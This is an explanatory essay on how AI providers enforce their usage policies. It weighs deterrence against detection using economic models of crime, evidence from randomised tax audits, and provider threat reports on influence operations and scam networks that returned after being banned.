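# Deterrence versus detection in enforcing AI usage policies

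## How AI providers enforce their rules, and the two ways enforcement can work

AI providers are companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. They publish usage policies, which set out what people may not do with their models. Any use that breaks a provider's policy is a violation, even if nobody notices it. Providers look for violations with software and human reviewers. They respond with warnings, suspensions and account bans, and sometimes report violations to the police.

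Enforcement can reduce misuse through detection, where a provider catches people and cuts them off, or through deterrence, where people hold back because they expect to be caught. Tax authorities and police forces can reduce offending in the same two ways, which economists have modelled since the 1960s. It matters which effect is larger, because detection depends on how good a provider's monitoring is, while deterrence depends on what users believe about it.

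### What the rules forbid

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 different restrictions. Developers make these rules legally binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence. The rules also let developers punish violations, for instance by limiting how many requests a user may send or by closing the account. At that time, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments of American AI companies required anyone to enforce a usage policy, though Chinese rules from 2023 did require providers to act against illegal use.

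OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, cover conduct ranging from weapons development, terrorism and child sexual abuse to academic dishonesty, spam, real-money gambling and using the model's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect eight days earlier, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including through another company's app. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

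Providers' lists of prohibited uses differ. Anthropic forbids erotic chats and Google forbids pornographic content, while OpenAI's list contains no general ban on sexual content involving adults. A count of violations at one provider therefore measures something different from a count at another. Even a single policy covers people with very different motives, and there is no reason to expect the same threat to deter both a student who hands in a generated essay and someone who wants to build a bomb.

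OpenAI once required developers to register their applications. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it dropped that requirement and announced that it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods instead. OpenAI still requires advance approval in a few cases, such as national security work and services that pass on direct access to its models. Nearly everyone else can start using the models without approval, and OpenAI enforces its rules after that.

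### From refusal to police report

The first barrier is the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering historical or factual questions about it. Klyman calls this kind of rule a model behaviour policy, because it governs what the model does, and separates it from a usage policy, which governs what the user does. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that block some outputs, and tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A refusal can therefore stop a harmful answer without anyone deciding whether the user did something wrong.

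Providers also run automated detection systems alongside the model. The most common kind is a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, here roughly "likely violation" and "probably harmless". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI also takes reports from users. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's similar plan for preventing severe misuse, which combines classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activity, and people who audit generated content. They add that a provider could restrict a user who often triggers the monitors.

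A classifier's flag indicates only a possible violation, since a novelist and a stalker, for example, may type similar sentences. At OpenAI, trained reviewers then look at the flagged exchange in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour over time. They may find a violation, pass the case on for closer investigation, or dismiss it. OpenAI says this step is needed because automated systems can pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

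The mildest penalty is a warning. OpenAI tells users that a warning does not in itself suspend or close their account, but that further violations may lead to either. On the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google promises to notify users once it has confirmed a violation. If violations are repeated, it may restrict the person's use of its AI products or of their whole Google account, which for many people also holds their email and photographs. Anthropic treats businesses differently from individuals. It warns customers who build on its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. The person who typed the offending prompt into a customer's app may never hear of the warning.

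The providers also differ in how sure they say they must be before acting. Google refers to confirmed violations, while Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access when it merely suspects a violation. Acting on suspicion catches more violators but also raises the risk of false positives, in which the provider treats legitimate users as violators.

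Penalties more severe than a warning include temporary suspension and permanent account closure. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked response as the company's typical reaction to problematic content, with bans for egregious behaviour in a very limited set of circumstances. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), though its reasons for banning include signing up from an unsupported country. Providers don't have to apply the penalties in order. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and the user's record, and if it finds that someone has used its tools to assist in violence, it aims to revoke access immediately, ban the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

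All three companies accept appeals. OpenAI and Google put a link in the notice, and Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach a form.

Reporting a user to the authorities is the last step in enforcement and has its own criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic report the apparent child sexual abuse material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of violence to others. It applies this test flexibly because someone planning an attack may never type out the target, means and timing. Most bans, even for violence, do not lead to a report.

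Users see the refusals, warnings and bans they receive, but not the work of the classifiers and reviewers. Someone who violates the policy and hears nothing cannot tell whether the provider missed the violation, noticed it and let it pass, or has started an investigation.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and detection

Two separate measures are needed because users can't see everything that happens. The detection rate is the share of all violations that the provider catches. The perceived detection rate is how likely a user thinks it is that a violation will be caught. These rates can differ widely in either direction. A provider may catch half of all violations while users think nobody is looking, or it may catch one in a hundred while users think someone reads every chat.

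Deterrence prevents violations by making people expect to be caught and penalised. Specific deterrence changes the later behaviour of people the provider has caught or checked, such as a user who stops after a warning. General deterrence changes the behaviour of people who have not been checked but know that the provider checks others. Both depend on the perceived detection rate, so the true rate affects deterrence only to the extent that people learn of it.

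Incapacitation prevents further violations on an account by removing the violator's access, whatever that person believes or has learned. It works only on people the provider has caught, so it depends on the actual detection rate, and it lasts only until the person regains access. Refusals and real-time blocks also work on users who don't fear punishment, but they stop only one answer and leave the user free to try again.

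A single ban removes the person, may teach them something for their next account, and may deter others who hear about it. These effects are hard to separate in practice, and a count of bans alone cannot separate them.

### The economic model

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set aside theories that explained crime by inherited traits or social alienation and treated it as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected utility (the average satisfaction, weighted by the chances) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the person's income from the offence, including any psychic reward, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the probability of conviction. The expected utility of offending is then

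EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

An offender gains Y from a violation and, with probability p, is caught and receives a penalty f. The average outcome is therefore Y − pf. If Y is the gain over the best lawful alternative, someone who cares only about the average outcome will commit the violation when Y exceeds pf, the chance of being caught times the penalty.

Suppose a spammer expects a campaign written by a chatbot to earn $50 more than honest work would, and estimates that losing the account would cost $200. If the spammer thinks the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected penalty is $20, so the spammer runs the campaign. If the spammer thinks the chance is 30%, the expected penalty is $60, so the spammer doesn't run it. The decision depends on the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught, whatever the provider's true detection rate is.

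In this simple version, only the product of the chance of being caught (p) and the penalty (f) matters. Becker noted that because detection costs money and some penalties cost very little, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them severely. AI providers cannot do this, since on their own authority they can impose little worse than loss of access. With the penalty capped, deterrence has to depend mostly on how likely users think they are to be caught. There is also some reason to think that this likelihood would matter more than severity even without the cap. Becker cited the common view among judges and lawyers that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, along with early estimates for seven American felonies that usually supported it. In the model, this implies that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they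 face.

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo carried the approach over to taxes. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, later restated their model in a few lines. A taxpayer with a fixed income chooses how much of it to hide. On each hidden dollar the taxpayer saves the tax rate t if nobody finds out. On discovery, which comes with probability p, the taxpayer owes a higher penalty rate θ in place of the ordinary tax. Hiding a dollar therefore saves t and costs pθ on average, and a taxpayer will hide at least something whenever

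t > pθ.

Dislike of risk affects how much income a person hides, but not whether they evade tax at all, because hiding the first dollar puts so little at stake. Sandmo therefore distinguishes the number of people who evade from the amount each evader conceals. Enforcing AI usage policies might likewise make violators stop altogether, or might only make each of them violate less often.

Taken literally, the formula predicts far too much cheating. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, everyone whose chance of discovery is below one half should evade, and realistic audit rates are well below one in ten. Sandmo gives several reasons why fewer people evade. Taxpayers act on their own estimate of the odds of discovery, which some data put much higher than the real audit rate. For many employees, discovery is almost certain because their employers report their wages directly. People may also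 fear the disgrace of exposure or have a conscience. When Sandmo adds conscience to the model, a person starts evading only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty by some margin. This changes who evades, but among those who do, a higher chance of discovery or a higher penalty still reduces the amount.

Only people who would otherwise violate a usage policy can be counted as deterred. Most people who never ask a chatbot for help with fraud presumably do not qualify, because they do not want to commit fraud and would not do so even if monitoring ended.

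According to Becker, the model requires only that people respond, on the whole, to the odds and penalties as they see them, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. But several of its assumptions fit AI poorly. It treats a violation as a deliberate choice, while users who have never read the policy may break it unknowingly, and a penalty can't deter them from breaking a rule they don't know exists. The basic tax version treats everyone who is discovered as convicted, which leaves out reviewers who dismiss flags and appeals that reverse bans. The model also assumes that the penalty hurts the violator. Finally, it compares the violation with the person's best alternative without considering whether that alternative is harmless. Becker noted that offenders substitute one offence for another. Someone deterred by one provider's policy may take the same request to another provider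 or to a freely downloadable model, which looks like perfect deterrence to the first provider.

### Why better enforcement can mean fewer bans

A hypothetical example shows what the model implies for enforcement statistics. Suppose 10,000 people would each violate a provider's usage policy once if nothing deterred them. Enforcement initially deters 2,000 of them. The other 8,000 violate the policy, the provider catches 10% of them, and its periodic report shows 800 bans.

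The provider then doubles its detection rate to 20%, and users notice. Now 7,000 people hold back and 3,000 go ahead. The provider catches 20% of them and reports 600 bans. Violations have dropped by more than 60%, but the number of bans, which is the only published figure, has fallen by a quarter, so a reader might conclude that the provider has become less strict.

| Situation | Detection rate | Deterred | Violators | Banned | Not caught |
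|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 7,200 |
| Detection doubles, users notice | 20% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Detection doubles, nobody notices | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Detection slips, nobody notices | 7.5% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 600 | 7,400 |

In the last row, a provider whose monitoring has got worse reports 600 bans, the same number as the provider that has prevented most of the misuse, so the ban count alone can't distinguish the two.

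In Becker's notation, the number of offenders punished is pO, the probability of conviction times the number of offences. When p doubles, pO falls only if O drops by more than half. In the example, half would be 4,000 violators and only 3,000 remain, so the number caught falls. Economists call this responsiveness an elasticity, the percentage fall in offences for each one per cent rise in p. The number caught falls when the elasticity is above one, and here it is about 1.4, a strong response. For major American felonies, Becker reported elasticities generally below one. At those values, better detection prevents some crimes but still produces more convictions. Successful deterrence can therefore lower the ban count, but a falling count is not the usual sign of success.

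The example also favors deterrence because it stops after one round. Suppose instead that the original 8,000 violators would each violate once a month, that nobody new joins them, and that fear of being caught deters none of them. A provider that catches and bans 10% of the remaining violators every month has about 2,260 left after a year, fewer than the 3,000 who went ahead under strong deterrence. Incapacitation alone can achieve this reduction if every ban holds. If banned users open new accounts and keep violating, the number stays at 8,000 however many bans the provider reports.

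It is unclear whether enforcing AI usage policies prevents more misuse by discouraging people or by catching them. On one view, most of the gain comes from people who never try, because believable enforcement influences far more users than any provider could catch. On the other, the people who do the most harm pay little attention to the odds of being caught, which they cannot see, and refusals, classifiers and bans are what stop them. Arithmetic cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how strongly people respond to the odds they perceive and on whether banning an account keeps the person off the service.

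## The case that enforcement works mainly by deterring: evidence from tax audits

The effects of enforcement are easier to measure in taxation than in AI misuse because they can be counted in money. When a tax authority audits someone, it checks their return against receipts, bank records and other evidence, and collects any unpaid tax. That sum is the gain from catching the person. If the person reports more income in later years, the extra tax is the gain from changing their behaviour, and researchers can compare the two directly.

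In Britain and the United States, the later gain from tax audits is larger than the first, and in the American data it is about three times as large. If enforcing AI usage policies works the same way, a provider that judges its monitoring by the number of violators it catches is measuring only the smaller part of the benefit.

### Why researchers use random audits

Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look suspicious, so audited taxpayers differ from others before the audit starts. If they pay more tax than others three years later, the audit may have changed their behaviour, or their incomes may have been rising anyway. Comparing each person's payments before and after the audit doesn't solve the problem, because a taxpayer audited for reporting an unusually low income would probably have reported more the next year even without an audit.

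Random audits avoid this problem. The tax authority chooses whom to audit by lottery, so the audited taxpayers differ from the rest only by chance. If both groups are large enough to rule out luck, any lasting difference in what they pay must come from the audits.

The method still works when the authority fails to audit everyone it selects. British tax offices carried out only about two thirds of the random audits assigned to them, largely because they were short of staff, and the cases they skipped may not have been typical. Researchers therefore compare everyone selected with people who weren't, and divide the difference by the share audited. If the people selected paid £100 more on average, two thirds of them were audited, and selection had no effect on the rest, then an audit raised payments by £150 on average.

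### Most of the money arrives after the audit

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used a British audit programme that selected more than 53,000 income tax returns at random. The programme covered people who file their own returns, about a third of British taxpayers, including the self-employed, landlords, company directors and many pensioners. The researchers matched each person selected with six others who could have been selected that year but were not, and followed both groups' returns until 2012. The tax authority used the same wording as in its ordinary audits, so people did not know they had been selected at random.

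According to the more detailed working paper by Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), auditors found unpaid tax in 36% of the returns they checked. These taxpayers owed £2,314 more on average, which comes to about £830 per audit when the audits that found nothing are included. An audited taxpayer then paid £1,230 more over the next five years than they would have without the audit, and £1,530 more over eight years. The later payments therefore make up 60% of the total extra tax after five years and 65% after eight, the same range as in the published version.

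Only people with errors in their returns changed their behaviour after an audit. Nobody knows what audits of the unaudited group would have found, so the study compared people who had already been audited with people who were audited later and had the same result. Taxpayers whose returns were correct reported no more tax afterwards. For those who had underpaid, an audit raised the likelihood of reporting more tax than before by 18 percentage points, whether or not they had received a penalty.

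Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) report even larger later effects for the United States in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. They estimate that a dollar spent on audits initially raises $2.17. When they include later years' payments, an additional dollar spent auditing taxpayers above the 90th income percentile raises more than $12, and one spent auditing people with below-median incomes raises $5.

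The $12 figure combines several estimates, which Boning and colleagues set out step by step in a 2023 version of the paper. They began with about 710,000 in-person audits of tax returns for 2010 to 2014. An average audit cost $6,418, mostly for management, training, offices and computers, and brought in $13,930, or $2.17 per dollar spent. The figure was almost the same, $2.18, for taxpayers between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

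An additional audit costs less than an average one, because the tax service already pays for its headquarters and central administration. The researchers treat 27% of costs as fixed, so the return on an additional dollar is 2.18 ÷ 0.73, or about $2.99. This assumes that additional audits would find as much unpaid tax as existing ones. To check, the researchers looked at a period when the audit rate fell by about 40%. If the tax service had dropped its least productive audits first, revenue per audit should have risen, but it hardly changed.

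The estimate of later payments comes from a separate American programme of random audits. Each audited person was matched with an unaudited person of similar income in the same category of taxpayers. The random audits initially collected $1,026 each on average, far less than audits of suspicious returns, but the audited people then paid around $300 more per year than their counterparts for as long as 14 years. If money is counted as worth 3% less for each year of delay, these later payments are worth an estimated $3,258 per audit, about 3.2 times the initial revenue.

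The total return per dollar is then

direct return × (1 + later revenue ÷ initial revenue) = 2.99 × (1 + 3,258 ÷ 1,026) ≈ 12.5.

The multiplication is the least certain step because it applies a ratio from random audits to audits of suspicious returns, on the assumption that people change their behaviour in proportion to the amount the auditors found. If a correction of $1,026 leads to $3,258 in later payments, a correction of $13,930 would have to lead to about $44,000. A comparison of people who had received ordinary audits with similar people who had not gave a ratio of about 2.5. That comparison isn't random, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend on using random audits. For the richest 1%, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the later effect is positive.

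Studies of targeted audits in other countries found similar effects. *Risk-based tax audits increase tax revenue by changing firm behaviour*, from the VATT Institute for Economic Research, reports that Finnish firms declared over 10% more profit immediately after an audit and kept declaring more for five years. In Italy, Pagani, Mazzolini and Santoro's *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* also found a lasting increase in reported income, but not among people whose audits found nothing. These studies are relevant to AI because providers' checks also mostly start with something suspicious.

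The American ratio is higher than the British one mainly because the effect of an audit lasted longer in the United States, where it showed no clear decline over 14 years. In Britain it had almost vanished by the eighth year. Both ratios compare what an audit collects with what the same person pays later, and in Britain the later money came only from people with errors in their returns. So even where deterrence brings in more money than detection, the authority has to detect the errors first.

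### Fear, information and learning

Economists call all of these later gains specific deterrence, but fear of punishment may account for only part of them. Advani and colleagues consider three explanations with different predictions. If people came to believe that penalties were harsher than they had thought, the change should be permanent. If they came to expect another audit, they should report more of every kind of income and then slip back at the same rate for each. The third possibility is that the tax authority now knows what the person really earns, in which case the gains should last longer for stable income. A pensioner with a fixed pension of £12,000 can't plausibly report £8,000 the year after an audit, but a plumber's income varies so much that the audited figure soon stops being a useful check.

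The British data fit the third explanation best. Six years after the audited return, the effect on reported pensions was still at 80% of its peak, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared within three years. Among people with two kinds of income, the effect on the steadier one lasted better in eight of ten comparisons. Chance would produce a result like that about one time in 18, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, audited people stopped cheating because the authority had become more likely to catch them. Merely threatening an audit would not have had this effect, because a threat gives the authority no new information.

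In Norway, audits changed taxpayers' behaviour even though very few people were fined. Norwegians receive tax returns that the authority has already filled in, but they can claim further deductions themselves. In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied about 30,000 people who had made such claims, roughly 3,500 of whom the authority had audited at random. About 36% of the audited people could not justify their claims. The authority charged them the ordinary tax they owed and fined only 1.5% of them. They still claimed less afterwards, by 12% in the first year and 5% in the fifth. In the published version of the paper, the improvement lasted six years.

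People whose claims were correct did not change their behaviour, and the audits had no effect on the income people reported elsewhere in their returns. The researchers suspect that many of those with incorrect claims had misunderstood the rules. Research on deliberate evasion usually focuses on the self-employed, but they made up only 14% of this group, compared with 25% of the people whose claims were correct.

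A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects of tax enforcement?* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2021), separated learning from fear more directly. It covered the roughly 15,000 taxpayers whose deductions looked most doubtful. The tax authority conducted desk audits of a random third. It sent another third a letter that asked them to recheck their deductions and mentioned that six in ten people in their situation made mistakes. The remaining third received neither.

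The following year, the audited group claimed 10,128 kroner less than the untreated group, a drop of 29%, and the group that got the letter claimed 3,900 kroner less. In a telephone survey, audited people thought a future audit somewhat more likely than the others did, but the difference was too small to explain the change in their behaviour. The letter did not change people's estimates of the risk. It apparently worked because some recipients checked the rules and corrected their mistakes.

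If so, audits should do little to change people who knowingly broke the rules. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, tested this with more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes, using tax officers' records of how serious each case was to separate honest mistakes from deliberate evasion. Over five years, the additional payments from people who had made honest mistakes came to 340% of what the auditors had originally corrected. The deliberate evaders paid some of what they owed and then showed no lasting improvement. The officers may sometimes have misjudged people's intentions, but the gap between the groups is too wide for a few mistakes to explain.

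Christiansen also calculated that the Danish authority could raise 87% more revenue by auditing the people most likely to learn from an audit instead of the worst offenders. He notes that taxpayers might find this unfair, and suggests that the authority could send people personal guidance instead, at lower cost.

Pakistan provides the clearest case of audits that detected a lot of evasion without measurably deterring it. From 2013 to 2015, its tax authority chose firms for audit by public lottery because it was defending its usual selection method in court. In *Detection Without Deterrence*, Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) examined audits of value-added tax, a sales tax that firms collect and pass on. Almost a third of firms had evaded it. The audits had no effect on any of more than ten measures of later behaviour, including sales, costs and tax owed, even among firms that the auditors had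 caught.

The paper gives two reasons. Sales to consumers leave few records, so a firm that hid such sales before an audit could hide them just as easily afterwards. Firms could also dispute what the auditors found, and they voluntarily paid only 2% of it at the time of the audit. Best's *A Bird in the Hand*, a later version of the paper, puts the share that the authority eventually recovered at 22% in its abstract.

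Norway and Pakistan both imposed little punishment, but only the Norwegian taxpayers changed their behavior. One likely reason is that the Norwegian authority could check the same deduction the next year and refuse it again. A Pakistani shop that sold goods for cash had no such reason to expect another challenge.

### Whether people feel safer after an audit

The deterrence argument would fail if being caught made people less afraid of being caught again. Economists use the term "bomb-crater effect" for the belief that one audit will not be followed by another. The name comes from First World War soldiers, who are said to have sheltered in bomb craters because they believed a second shell would not land in the same place. Several laboratory experiments have found that people cheat more right after an audit. If AI users reacted the same way, they could commit more violations right after a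 warning.

In *Tax compliance after an audit*, Kasper and Rablen (2023) investigated why the laboratory results differ from those of real audits. They had 273 people in Vienna play a game for money. In each round, players received an income, decided how much of it to declare, and paid 25% tax on that amount. Anyone caught cheating in an audit paid a fine of twice the tax they had evaded. Players also guessed how likely an audit was, and earned more for accurate guesses. The game had three versions, each with a different way of selecting players for audit.

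| How the game selected players | What players knew | Change in declared share of income after an audit |
|---|---|---|
| At random, 10% each round | The exact probability | −13.2 percentage points |
| At random, 11% each round | Only that it lay between 5% and 15% | −2.8 points, not clearly different from zero |
| The 10% who declared least | The selection rule | +19.2 points |

The bomb-crater effect appeared clearly in the first version. Players estimated the risk of an audit 4.3 percentage points lower right after being audited, although they saw on screen every round that the risk was always 10%. In the third version, an audit meant that a player had declared less than most of the others, and players responded by declaring more.

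Part of the drop in the first version is an artefact of the method. A player who declared everything in the audited round could only declare the same or less afterwards, so any random variation looks like a decline. When Kasper and Rablen removed these players, along with unaudited players who had declared nothing and could not go lower, the change went from −13.2 to +7.3 points. The players' mistaken belief that they were now safer weakened but did not disappear.

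Studies of real taxpayers give little support to the bomb-crater effect. Neither the British nor the Norwegian random audits led to worse reporting on average, even among people whose returns were correct. Kasper and Rablen mention two earlier field studies that found a decline in this group, but one used a shorter run of the British data, and Advani and colleagues later found no decline in the longer run. When Kotsadam and colleagues asked people directly about the risk of an audit, those who had been audited thought another one more likely.

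An AI provider's checks resemble the third version of the game more than the first, since classifiers and reviewers look for particular kinds of content. Someone warned after asking for phishing emails has good reason to connect the warning to the request. The effect might still appear if a provider sent warnings that users could not link to anything they had done.

### Audits in person and by letter

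Most of the British and American evidence comes from thorough audits by trained staff. AI providers with hundreds of millions of users could not examine every suspicious account this thoroughly, and many of their messages to users are standard notices. The nearest equivalent in taxation is the audit by letter, in which the tax authority asks for documents about a few items and never meets the taxpayer.

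Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared in-person audits with audits by letter among about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Just over 3,000 had an in-person audit of their 2014 return, and almost 14,000 had an audit by letter. The tax service had selected the audited people because of their risk scores, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited group to match them on more than 200 characteristics. This is weaker evidence than random selection would give, because the groups may still differ in ways that tax data don't capture.

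The effect of an audit depended heavily on when it began. Reported tax rose by an average of 42% over the following two years when an in-person audit began before the taxpayer had filed the next return, and by 21% when it began afterward. Audits by letter that began after the next return raised reported tax by 26% in the first year, similar to the effect of an in-person audit at less than a tenth of the cost ($564 against $6,418). But letter audits that began before the next return lowered reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. The researchers could not explain this decline, though they ruled out differences in the tax issues under review and suggest that the cause may be psychological.

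Many people who are audited by letter don't realise it. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people audited this way said they had not been audited. Another report they cite found that 40% of people who received these letters never replied. Users could easily misunderstand or ignore a brief automated warning about an AI conversation too, and a person who doesn't understand that the provider has caught them has little reason to behave differently.

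### People whom nobody has audited

All of these studies measure what happens to people after they are checked. The boldest version of the deterrence argument is that checks also deter people who haven't been checked, and this claim has the weakest evidence. Boning and colleagues leave this general deterrence out of their calculation, so they describe their estimates as a possible lower bound.

Alm, Jackson and McKee collect older estimates of how much audits raise from people who are not audited in *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance Behavior*. Jeffrey Dubin, Michael Graetz and Louis Wilde compared American states between 1977 and 1986 and concluded in 1990 that every dollar collected from audits came with another six from people who had not been audited. Dubin raised the figure to between eight and twelve dollars in 2004. An earlier study using 1969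 data found almost three dollars, and only for high-income wage earners. If six is right, auditors directly collect one seventh of the money that audits bring in.

These numbers come from comparing places and years that differed not only in audit rates but also in other ways, such as tax laws and the state of the economy. The studies had no information about what taxpayers believed. The American tax service did not generally announce changes in its audit rate, so it is unclear how people would have known to respond. Alm and colleagues call both the size and the cause of these effects largely speculative.

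A laboratory experiment tested whether news about other people's audits and tax payments changes how much people declare. Students earned money, declared it for tax, and in some sessions could send each other messages, true or false, about what had happened to them. They declared more after reading that someone had been audited or had paid in full, and less after reading that someone had escaped an audit or had cheated. The estimated indirect effect was about four times the direct effect. An experiment with students can show that such news affects behaviour, but not how much of it real taxpayers hear.

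Kasper and Rablen cite three studies from outside the laboratory in which people complied more after observing someone else's audit. In Pakistan, by contrast, the tax authority replaced its audit lottery with a public rule about which firms it would audit, and Best found no response to the resulting changes in the probability of an audit. General deterrence therefore seems to exist in some places, but nobody has shown convincingly that it is several times as large as the direct effect of audits.

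AI users may hear even less about enforcement than taxpayers do, because most of them use a chatbot alone. Those who do share their experiences may weaken deterrence. The laboratory results suggest that users will break the rules more often if they read a forum full of posts from people who broke them without consequences.

### From taxpayers to AI users

Every estimate of specific deterrence in taxation depends on audited taxpayers having to file again the next year, under the same name and with the same authority. When a provider permanently closes an account, there is no later behaviour on that account to improve. The tax results therefore apply mainly to warnings and temporary suspensions, after which the person can still use the account. According to OpenAI, warnings are more common than bans.

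Whether a warning prevents more violations than a ban depends on how many banned people come back. Suppose a provider catches 100 people, each of whom would otherwise commit ten more violations in the next year. A warning that reduces their violations by 40% prevents 400. A ban prevents all 1,000 if everyone stays away, but only 300 if 70 of the 100 open new accounts and carry on as before. With these numbers, the warning does better if more than 60% of banned users return. The figures are invented, but a provider could get real ones by choosing at random which minor violators to warn and comparing how the two groups behave afterward.

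A warning also lets a provider keep using what it learned from reviewing an account. If Advani and colleagues are right, audits work in part because the tax authority knows more about a person afterwards and can use this knowledge the next time. A provider that has reviewed an account likewise knows what to look for in it, but if it bans the account, it can't use that knowledge unless it can link the old account to a new one. However, a review may add less to what a provider knows than an audit adds to what a tax authority knows, because the provider could already read the conversations, while a tax authority often cannot see someone's income until it asks.

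In one respect, later behaviour matters more to an AI provider than to a tax authority. A tax authority that discovers evasion can collect the missing money, but a provider that discovers a finished fraud campaign cannot return the victims' savings by closing the account. Unless the provider blocks a harmful answer before the user sees it, almost all the benefit of catching someone comes from preventing future misuse by that person or by others who hear about it. But some of this benefit comes from incapacitation rather than deterrence, and the tax studies cannot measure incapacitation because audited people remain taxpayers.

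The most serious difficulty is that warnings may not deter people who break the rules on purpose. The results from Norway and Denmark suggest that a clear warning would lead many users who break a rule unknowingly to comply. But Christiansen found no lasting change among deliberate evaders, who are the closest match to people running scams or trying to build weapons. Average effects can obscure how such people respond. In the British audits, the 4% of underpaying taxpayers who owed the most accounted for over 42% of the missing money, while the 60% who owed the least accounted for 9%. If the harm from AI misuse is as concentrated, warnings could stop most violations without preventing most of the harm.

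## The case that enforcement works mainly by catching and blocking

The case for catching and blocking starts from the possibility that a small number of deliberate violators do most of the harm. If so, a provider may prevent more harm by stopping them than by making everyone else a little more careful. On this view, the worst offenders work in organised groups, expect to lose accounts, and open new ones when they do. A provider has little to threaten them with, so it should find them quickly, repair the safeguards they got past, and pass the evidence to other companies and the police.

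Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which providers describe groups they have caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. These groups repeatedly used ChatGPT to speed up work they were already doing, such as translating messages, writing posts or fixing code.

### Groups that come back

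In October 2024 OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a covert influence operation (a propaganda campaign that hides who is behind it). It came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. A year later OpenAI reported that it had banned new accounts writing for the same operation. Their texts appeared on websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before.

In the meantime, the operators had moved from AI images to video. They had once produced unusually many images but now rarely asked ChatGPT for any. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign propaganda, also observed that their use of AI images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their findings. For the videos, they had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, cut it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a description of a matching video clip for each piece, apparently to feed into another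 company's AI. By January 2025, three months after the exposure, an AI-generated newsreader was praising Russia on the operation's TikTok account.

Specific deterrence failed here. These people carried on after OpenAI had caught them and publicly described their work. The bans did not incapacitate them for long, and they responded to enforcement by avoiding what had given them away. The operation had few followers in any case, with 172 on its main X account in August 2025.

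Other groups plan for enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese technology company, that posed as ordinary Americans complaining about data centres. The team used ChatGPT to edit its work reports, which recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. These plans concerned social media accounts, but a team that prepares to lose those is unlikely to be shocked by losing a chatbot account. It had also evaded one of OpenAI's barriers by disguising its location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

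Fraud rings behave similarly. OpenAI found that large scam centres very often try to start again with a few changes after a disruption. When WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups of one operation, probably based in Cambodia, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a user who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice, and who therefore probably did not believe that OpenAI was watching.

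Some people who misuse AI may not be free to stop. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network that probably operated in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. They also kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances. But the economic model of deterrence assumes that offenders weigh the gain against the penalty, and a worker held in debt bondage does not have that choice. The penalty would have to deter the bosses, who may never use the account themselves and can give the worker another one if it is banned.

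### What one caught account can reveal

OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, sent further evidence to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to regain access. OpenAI does not say what the group did next. Judging by the scammers' messages, they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars.

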